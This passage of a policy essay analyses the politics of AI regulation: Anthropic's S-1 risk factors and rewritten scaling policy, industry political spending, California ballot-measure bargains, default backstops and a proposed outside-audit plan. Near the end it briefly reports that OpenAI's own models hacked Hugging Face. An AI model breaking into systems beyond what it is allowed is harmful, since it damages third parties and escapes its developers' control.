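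A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to want rules that bind its competitors. It also has less reason to spend money on its own safeguards to forestall regulation, since a competitor's accident could lead to regulation anyway.

### How do other companies' filings compare?

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News. That is about 15% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic, even though SpaceX also has to cover rockets and satellites.

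The difference does not show that Anthropic expects stricter regulation. Anthropic has a commercial reason to write more about AI's dangers, because it presents itself to customers and investors as the company that is candid about them. Its dispute with the Pentagon also gave its lawyers more events to describe.

OpenAI's risk factors are still private. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on 8 June 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that it probably won't go public before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. A search for warnings about regulation would therefore find far more from Anthropic than from OpenAI, whatever the two companies privately believe.

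Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* suggests that Anthropic may have filed when it did so that its share sale would come before a more hostile Congress took office. This is possible, but OpenAI faced the same election and chose to wait. Such decisions usually depend heavily on a company's need for money and the state of the stock market.

Companies already listed offer a better comparison because they update their risk factors every year. Microsoft's 2023 annual report, for example, mentioned possible liability under proposed EU AI legislation a year before the AI Act entered into force. Anthropic has no earlier public filing to compare, but its future annual reports could show how it responds to the new Congress.

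### Why did Anthropic rewrite its safety policy?

Unlike a list of risks, a policy post can explain a company's reasoning, but the company chooses which reasons to give, usually after it has made the decision. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and blamed slow government action for part of the change (Anthropic, 2026).

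Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of conditional commitments. If a model became capable enough to help somebody build a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining the second and third in detail and leaving the fourth and above mostly for later.

Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that lawmakers would eventually draw on it. Forestalling regulation was not its reason for adopting the policy. It also expected some later safeguards to be too difficult for one company alone, and hoped that by then governments would recognise the danger and help coordinate those safeguards.

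OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic put its third-level safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost.

Anthropic gave three reasons why it could not keep the higher levels as they were:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. This made it harder to persuade others to act.
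- **An "anti-regulatory political climate".** Governments had put competitiveness and growth first, and discussions of safety had made little headway at the federal level.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

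Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would have met them easily, but said that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry instead:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Conditions that Anthropic set for its own training and releases | An ambitious set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
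| What Anthropic will do alone | Meet the policy's conditions | Pursue a separate set of measures whatever its rivals do |
| Safety targets | Requirements for launching a model | Public but non-binding goals, with Anthropic grading its own progress |
| Reporting | An early version of a risk report in May 2025 | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

The new policy requires Anthropic to report more, but loosens the requirements it must meet before building a more powerful model. The risk reports will also describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends for everyone. Anthropic hopes publicising the gap will help change government policy.

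### Slow government or fast competitors?

Competition is the obvious alternative explanation. A developer that pauses to build better safeguards may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* when the new policy came out that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

The policy's history supports this explanation. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the commentator itbb points out that the original text let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Anthropic wrote that clause in 2023, long before it described the political climate as anti-regulatory.

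Anthropic had also loosened its commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson attributed the change to an October 2024 policy revision, and the company later said its policy at the time did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete noted the policy still lacked the detailed warning signs promised in 2023.

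The October 2024 revision came before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so his administration's opposition to AI rules cannot explain it. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 probably does not explain it either, because the veto came only a few weeks before the revision and a company likely needs longer than that to rewrite such a policy.

itbb adds that every loosening happened at a higher company valuation. This is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic's value rose so quickly that almost anything it did after 2023 would fit the same pattern.

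Slow government and competition are also hard to separate because each makes the other matter more. A law binding every frontier developer would have made a strict policy less of a competitive handicap. With no serious competitors, Anthropic could have kept many of its commitments without such a law. But slow government would still hinder the safeguards that need help from national security agencies, even if a company had no rivals.

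Anthropic also hoped its policy would make a law more likely, whereas the firms in the economic models adopt voluntary measures to make one less likely. Suppose a strict commitment costs a developer $200 million in lost business, and a law binding its rivals would be worth $2 billion to it. The commitment is worth making for that purpose if it raises the chance of the law by more than 10 percentage points. If Congress seems unlikely to act whatever the developer does, the commitment would not be worth the lost business.

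The policy post is therefore good evidence that Anthropic saw little prospect of federal safety rules in February 2026. Anthropic had made a similar complaint the previous September, when it backed SB 53 partly because AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). But the post does not show that Anthropic would have kept its commitments if Congress had been more active.

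By October 2026 federal officials had forced Anthropic's models offline and legislators were negotiating over frontier safety bills. Yet thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company even if rivals did not, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. This suggests that political interest alone was not enough to restore the earlier commitments. But Congress had still not bound Anthropic's competitors, so both explanations remain possible. If rivals voluntarily adopted strict limits and Anthropic then restored its own, competition would look like the more important cause.

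### What can political spending show?

A company's political spending shows what it thinks is worth changing, but not how likely it thinks a bill is to pass. For example, a developer could reasonably spend $40 million fighting a bill if that lowered the chance from 60% to 50% of a rule that would cost it $500 million. The same spending would make equal sense if it lowered the chance from 3% to 2% of a rule that would cost $5 billion, because either reduction is worth $50 million.

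Developers that support regulation spend money too. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new safety policy that loosened its promises about its own conduct. The same month, it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Loosening its own promises while funding a campaign for rules that apply to everyone fits Anthropic's explanation that the hardest safeguards need collective action, but a company worried mainly about its competitors would have done the same.

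Anthropic's $20 million donation is large by the standards of political campaigns but small for the company. According to figures that thezvi quotes, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments by the end of June, so the donation was about 0.015% of that. It shows which outcome Anthropic prefers, but little about how much the company would sacrifice to get it.

Leading the Future, the best-known group on the other side, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group wants one national framework for AI rather than differing state laws.

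Brockman's gift is evidence of what one senior executive wants, but OpenAI as a company may have other priorities. Wealthy donors also care about many issues. Engadget reports that Musk spent heavily to support Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, but Musk's businesses and political interests are so varied that the spending reveals almost nothing about his view of AI rules.

Lobbying reports have similar limits. Companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but they don't have to divide the total between bills or say which side they took. OpenAI's spending rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from about $280,000 to about $720,000. Both spent roughly $3 million in 2025, although they often disagreed about regulation. Meta, a much larger company with many other disputes in Washington,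 spent more than $20 million a year. The increases at OpenAI and Anthropic may partly reflect concern about new rules, but fast-growing companies also acquire interests in government contracts, chips, energy and immigration.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

A political group's choice of target can reveal more than its budget does. In November 2025 Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed but Governor Hochul had not yet signed.

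One House member among 435 can do little to pass a federal law, so opposing Bores made more sense as a warning to other politicians that they could lose an election if they sponsored a strict AI bill. This threat took the same form as those legislators make to companies, and the donors made it credible by committing the money in advance and in public, which is consistent with Schelling's account of credible threats. Leading the Future followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 against candidates it considered hostile.

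The campaign is good evidence that the donors took state bills seriously. They would have had little reason to make an example of a sponsor if they had expected the sponsor's bills to fail or be overridden by Congress. But they may have thought each bill was unlikely to pass and still found it worthwhile to discourage dozens of them at once.

The advertisements attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration authorities rather than over AI. Campaigns choose messages they think will move voters, so the donors' strategists presumably doubted that Manhattan Democrats would punish a candidate for regulating AI companies. Leading the Future's opponents also saw the race as a test, and a group allied with Public First Action paid for advertisements supporting Bores.

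A threat to punish legislators who sponsor AI bills is weaker if many of them win anyway. Wiener and Rutinel, who sponsored AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats in November, and Hashim thinks legislators now fear the industry's campaign groups less. Donors who want to stop strict bills may have to spend more to have the same effect, or accept that some rules are coming and try to influence their terms.

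### Fear, influence or an attempt to write the rules

Developers may spend money on politics because they fear a particular rule, because every large industry seeks influence, or because they expect rules and want to shape them. A company that fears a rule is likely to concentrate its money on the bills and sponsors that threaten it most, as Leading the Future did with Bores. Spending on general influence is likely to grow with the business and cover many subjects, as most corporate lobbying does. A company that considers rules inevitable is likely to propose its own drafts and accept some costs in return for terms it finds acceptable.

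Lansing cites an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Anthropic may sincerely want the government to have this power, but drafting the bill also lets the company propose the threshold for using it. Lansing reads the effort as an attempt to keep regulation in the company's own hands. Anthropic could have both motives, and the bill's text would not show which came first.

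Other developers received much the same signals about bills, elections and federal preemption but responded differently:

| Developer | Response to proposed or new rules | Political money and filings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 and promoted its own federal bill | Gave $20 million to Public First Action; published an S-1 with 93 pages of risk factors |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 but signed the European Code of Practice | Its president helped fund Leading the Future; its draft S-1 is confidential |
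| Meta | Refused to sign the European Code | Set up its own committees in 2025 to spend on state elections |
| xAI | Signed only the Code's safety chapter and sued Colorado | Its parent company, SpaceX, published 38 pages of risk factors |

In the months after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, Meta decided to spend on state elections. It would have had less reason to do so if it had been confident that Congress would soon override the states.

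The companies could reasonably have made such different choices even if they agreed about the odds. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that value its reputation for safety, and it already does much of what the disclosure laws require, so those laws add little burden. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has released many of its models for anyone to download. It cannot recall those copies if a regulator later objects, so rules on releasing models could restrict it more than Anthropic.

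## How can advocates make a threat credible?

Advocates have no votes in a legislature, so a company has little reason to fear their disapproval alone. But they can change the facts the company uses to estimate its risk. In about 20 American states, including California, they can also propose a law directly to voters, and the governor cannot veto it.

### The 2018 privacy initiative

To put an ordinary law on the California ballot, sponsors must collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. In autumn 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, and Mary Ross, a former CIA analyst, proposed a privacy measure. It would have let consumers find out what personal information companies held about them, stop companies from selling it, and sue over violations without proving harm. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure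 and Sale Initiative (2018)* records that Mactaggart supplied about 98% of the campaign's $3.05 million.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2017 | Ross and Mactaggart file the final version |
| 18 December 2017 | They may start collecting signatures |
| 3 May 2018 | They report submitting 625,000 signatures; they need 365,880 valid ones |
| 25 June 2018 | The state confirms that they have enough |
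| 28 June 2018 | The legislature passes a privacy law, the governor signs it, and the sponsors withdraw their measure |

Companies first tried to defeat the measure. Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a committee that called it unworkable. Facebook stopped contributing in April 2018 and said it would support reasonable privacy measures. The public had just learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, so the initiative was probably not the company's only reason for changing course.

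A week before the deadline, the Associated Press (2018) reported that Mactaggart would withdraw his ballot measure if the legislature enacted a similar law in time. Capitol Weekly's *Brown signs data privacy bill; ballot fight avoided* describes a week of tense private talks between his campaign and internet companies. Legislators received the amended bill, AB 375, a day before the deadline and passed it 69 to 0 in one chamber and 36 to 0 in the other.

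Sponsors of a California ballot measure may withdraw it until the state certifies it for the ballot, 131 days before the election, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018). After 28 June, Mactaggart could no longer have offered to withdraw his measure, so anyone who wanted a compromise had to agree to it by then. Companies also had a reason to prefer a law passed by the legislature, because they could keep lobbying legislators to change it. Legislators generally cannot amend a law that California voters have passed unless the measure itself allows it.

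Suppose a ballot measure would cost a company $400 million and a campaign against it would cost $30 million. If the measure has a 20% chance of becoming law, fighting it has an expected cost of $110 million, and the company should refuse a compromise that costs $150 million. Once the sponsors have gathered the required signatures and the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost of fighting is $270 million, and the company should accept the compromise.

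The companies won several concessions. AB 375 let them charge different prices to customers who blocked the sale of their data, gave them 30 days to fix a violation and limited the damages they might owe. The law took effect only in January 2020, which left time to seek amendments. Consumers gained a right to have their data deleted, which the initiative had not offered.

This case is strong evidence that a ballot threat can produce a law, because the sponsors stated the bargain publicly and the legislature met its terms within days. It is much weaker evidence that a threat induces companies to change their behavior, because apart from Facebook's decision to stop funding the opposition, the companies mainly responded by negotiating over the text.

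A ballot threat also requires money. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two measures to create AI watchdogs but had no plan to pay for gathering signatures, which typically costs millions of dollars. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections, which included a stepsister who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic also opposed the measures. Oldham, who said he had written them himself with help from chatbots, withdrew them in February 2026. His proposals had almost no chance of becoming law, but OpenAI still acted against them.

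### The child-safety measures of 2025–26

Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, tried a similar method against chatbot companies. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill the group had co-sponsored to protect children from companion chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, the group promised to try the legislature again in 2026. It also filed a ballot measure with provisions similar to the bill's.

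In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated a chatbot law already in force. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) explains that under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. If 60% of voters had supported the stricter measure and 65% the milder one, only the milder one would have taken effect. A company can therefore defeat a popular measure without persuading anyone to vote against it.

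The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) called the merged proposal the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. In return, Common Sense gave up its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

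Other advocates objected to the measure. EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that said it would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules. LAist reported a critic's warning that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The difficulty of amending a ballot measure, which had given companies a reason to compromise in 2018, now worried people who wanted stronger rules.

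OpenAI soon gave up on the measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision on 12 February, but in March EPIC's coalition was still asking the company to withdraw the text completely.

The legislature then passed SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September. The legislators who wrote it called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output.

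OpenAI lobbied to shape Adam's Law, California's bill on chatbots, and publicly supported it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes tense negotiations that also involved Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. The law's duties do not apply to Anthropic because it does not allow users under 18.

The ballot threat deserves less credit for this law than it did in 2018. No one had a qualified measure to withdraw in exchange for legislation, and seven months passed between OpenAI's retreat and the signing. At least seven families had also sued OpenAI, and the company had moved from fighting every state AI law to trying to influence some of them. But the merged measure may have helped settle the terms, since its age checks and limits on advertising and emotional manipulation resemble those in the law. The advocates who rejected the January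 bargain also got better liability terms than the ballot measure offered.

### Rules that take effect by default

A legislature can decide in advance what will happen if a company or an agency does not act by a deadline. Delay usually helps opponents of a rule, but with this kind of backstop it hurts them.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the American television industry a year to create ratings for violent and sexual programmes. If the Federal Communications Commission did not find the industry's system acceptable, it would write rating guidelines itself with help from an advisory committee. The industry announced its ratings in December 1996, about seven weeks before the deadline. At first, the ratings showed only which ages a programme was suitable for. After parents' groups complained, most networks added labels for violence, sex and bad language in 1997, and the commission accepted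 the revised system the following year.

Congress has also used backstops against a slow agency. A 1984 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide how companies must treat hazardous wastes before burying them, and set deadlines for three groups of wastes. If the agency missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could still bury the wastes under certain conditions. But if it missed the third, on 8 May 1990, companies would be banned from burying any of the remaining wastes untreated.

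The EPA left many wastes in the first group without standards, but it issued the final set on time. The harsher default probably helped, although the agency also had more experience by then. Companies that relied on landfills had reason to want the agency to finish its rules, because having none would have been worse for them.

A backstop takes effect automatically if companies don't act, so it suits advocates who can win one legislative vote but doubt they could win a second. Australia's power to designate news platforms worked similarly, except that a minister had to choose to use it. The backstop's requirements must be unpleasant enough that companies would rather act, but not so damaging that legislators postpone them.

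### Sponsors, enforcers and voters

Most advocates need a legislator who can pass a bill. Scott Wiener had passed more than 100 state laws by October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, so developers had good reason to expect him to try again after the veto of SB 1047. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed AB 1064, worked on Adam's Law with Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot law that Governor Newsom signed, so together they knew a good deal about what Newsom would accept.

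Advocates can make a busy legislator's work easier by supplying expert witnesses, answers to likely objections and a draft bill that another state has already tried. But a sponsor who is good at passing bills is usually good at compromise too, and may trade away the clause the advocates care about most. Early in the process, the advocates and the sponsor should agree on which clause she will not give up.

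A proposed law can also fund its own enforcement. Mactaggart's first measure would have put 20% of penalties and settlements into a fund to cover the state's costs. His second created a privacy agency with about $10 million a year. It qualified for the ballot in June 2020, according to the California Secretary of State's *New Measure Eligible for California's November 2020 Ballot* (2020), and voters passed it that November.

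The agency still took until March 2025 to announce its first fine against an ordinary business under the privacy law, $632,500 from the carmaker Honda. Funding does not guarantee quick enforcement, but a regulator without it may be unable to act at all. A regular fee on companies is a safer source of funding than a share of fines, which shrinks when companies comply and gives the regulator a reason to look for violations that bring large fines.

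Legislators also have to believe they can survive the industry's opposition. When Wiener and Alex Bores announced their campaigns for Congress, many supporters of AI safety said they were giving each the legal maximum of about $7,000. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day. Other legislators could see that sponsoring a strict AI bill brings donors as well as hostile super PACs. Wiener won, but his seat was safely Democratic, so his victory is weak evidence of how a sponsor would fare in a close race.

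Advocates may not offer a donation in return for a vote, so they can only support legislators whose records they like. American charities may not support candidates at all. A charity that wants to combine research with campaigning needs a separate organisation for the campaigning.

### Making the promise believable

A company also has to believe that it will gain something by complying. Mactaggart's promise to withdraw the measure was unusually easy to believe because he and Ross had more control than most advocates have. They could withdraw it without anyone else's permission, and everybody would know by 28 June whether the legislature had met their condition.

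Advocates can make a specific demand. A company that agrees to "take safety seriously" can never be sure it has done enough. If advocates ask it to publish, by 30 June, an outside auditor's report on whether it followed its own safety policy, both sides can check whether it complied. The company might choose a lenient auditor, the kind of evasion Myerson warns about, so the demand should also specify who may do the audit and which records the auditor must see.

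The sponsor must be able to hold the bill back as well as pass it. A committee chair can usually decline to schedule a vote on her own bill, but a junior member may lose control of a bill once party leaders adopt it. When television networks agreed to add content labels in 1997, several leading members of Congress signed a letter saying that further laws on television content should wait. The letter gave the networks some reassurance but could not bind members who had not signed it.

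Advocates also cannot guarantee that other lawmakers or other states will refrain from regulating, and they lose credibility if they claim they can. Mactaggart returned with a tougher measure two years after his bargain. He had promised only to withdraw the first one, but a company that had hoped to face no further measures might trust the next such offer less.

A coalition can more easily keep a narrower promise, such as agreeing to stop campaigning for one named bill until a certain date. A sponsor can also write the promise into the bill by imposing lighter duties on companies that already meet a standard. Those companies then benefit from complying even if the bill passes, although other states could still treat them differently.

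### How a shallow concession can use up a threat

A company may satisfy the public with much less than advocates want, as Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found in their experiments with voters, activists and officials. Malhotra (2019) explains that participants first said how far they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about voluntary action by companies and answered again. The researchers varied two features of the voluntary action:

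- **Depth.** Companies would make their plastic containers with 70% recycled content in the demanding version and 30% in the modest one.
- **Breadth.** Either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

Breadth mattered more than depth. The researchers also simulated how often supporters of regulation would prevail:

| Voluntary action | Supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
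| None | 68% of cases |
| Modest, by every company | 16% |
| Demanding, by every company | 4% |

Demanding action made little difference when only half the companies took it. The modest industry-wide programme gave companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of the demanding one (52 versus 64 percentage points).

These percentages come from simulations based on people's answers to hypothetical cases, so they are not forecasts for AI bills. In a real campaign, advocates would also criticise a weak programme, and a serious accident could revive demand for a law. But the experiments give advocates good reason to worry about an agreement that every company joins and that requires little of them.

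In 2026 the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws asked developers to agree on a slower pace of development, with outside verification. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stresses that such a pact would not replace legislation. If the experiments are a guide, voters and other officials might treat it as a replacement anyway, particularly if every leading developer signed.

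Malhotra suggests that independent bodies should audit companies and tell the public what they find. Audits would expose broken promises, but they may be less effective against promises to do little. Participants in the experiments knew whether the containers had 30% or 70% recycled content, but still cared more about how many companies took part. Auditors may therefore need to judge whether a programme is good enough as well as whether the company followed it.

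An agreement can also have a sunset date, after which it lapses unless both sides renew it. The company then has to defend its record while people still remember the issue, instead of relying on an old promise for years. Meanwhile, the sponsor can keep the bill pending. California's legislative sessions last two years, so a sponsor can pass a bill through one chamber in the first year and hold it in the other until the second year.

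A company that has complied will wonder why the bill is still pending, which can make the promise to shelve it less believable. The sponsor can reduce this suspicion by publishing in advance which audit results would lead her to shelve the bill and which would lead her to call a vote.

### Should advocates rely on threats at all?

A serious threat may lead companies to lobby instead of comply. OpenAI first responded to Common Sense with a rival measure, and industry donors responded to the RAISE Act by campaigning against its sponsor. Advocates can improve their chances by asking for something much less burdensome than the threatened rule and by finding a company that will support them, as Anthropic supported SB 53.

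Companies can also learn from repeated failures to ignore the next bill. Suppose a company thinks a sponsor is equally likely to be serious or to want only publicity, and that a serious sponsor has a 40% chance of passing each bill while a publicity seeker has a 2% chance. The company would give the first bill a 21% chance of passing. After three failures, it would give the fourth only a 9% chance. But how a bill fails also matters. The governor vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064 after both chambers had passed them, and a related law followed each veto within about a year. Advocates should therefore be more willing to back a bill that might fail at the last step than one that will never get a hearing.

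An enacted rule is often better than any threat, because it lasts after public attention moves on and gives legislators something to amend. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after its own models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for a tougher version of a law it had once opposed.

Advocates who have the votes for a good law should usually pass it. A threat is more useful when they lack the votes, or when a dangerous practice must stop before a law could take effect. A threat can also help them get the votes, as Mactaggart's initiative did.

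### A plan for outside audits

Suppose advocates want every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its published safety framework, and to publish the auditor's conclusions. They could sensibly start in California, where SB 53 requires frameworks but not audits. Illinois has already passed a law requiring outside auditors, so advocates could copy much of its text.

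Their threat would be a California bill in 2027 that required two audits a year by auditors the state chose. A developer that published a satisfactory audit by 30 June 2027 could choose its own auditor and have only one audit a year until 2030. The plan would then strengthen each link in the chain from a bill to a binding rule:

| Step | Link it strengthens |
|---|---|
| Recruit a committee chair as sponsor, since Wiener is leaving for Congress, and consult the new governor's staff early | Enactment |
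| Build public support for legislators who back audits, especially in competitive districts | Enactment |
| Raise money for a November 2028 ballot measure with the same text, which its sponsors could withdraw until late June 2028 | Enactment, if the legislature stalls or the governor vetoes the bill |
| Limit the audit to factual questions about the developer's own commitments | Survival in court |
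| Lobby Congress for a federal floor that leaves stricter state audit rules in force | Survival of federal preemption |
| Charge developers an annual fee to pay for state staff who can check the audits | Enforcement |
| Publish the test for a satisfactory audit before developers have to meet it | The promise that compliance will pay |

Suppose a developer initially thinks the bill has a 30% chance of being enacted, a 60% chance of surviving if enacted, and a 40% chance of being enforced if it survives. The developer would then put the chance of a binding rule at 7.2%. If the plan raises the three figures to 50%, 70% and 70%, that chance rises to 24.5%.

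Suppose also that the strict version would cost the developer $100 million over several years and the lighter version $20 million. Ignoring the delay, an early audit would save the developer an expected $5.8 million before the advocates carry out their plan and $19.6 million afterwards. If the early audit costs $10 million, it is worth paying for only after the advocates have carried out their plan.

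Raising only the chance of enactment would increase the saving to $9.6 million, while raising only the chance of enforcement would increase it to $10.1 million. A campaign focused only on winning votes would therefore neglect enforcement, which matters about as much to the developer as enactment.

The lighter terms depend on each developer's own audit, so no developer could get them by leaving the work to its rivals. The advocates would also not need to promise that other states will hold back. The sponsor would call a vote on the bill even if every developer published a satisfactory audit, because the bill itself would contain the reward for early compliance. That should make it harder for the industry to replace the law with a shallow collective promise.
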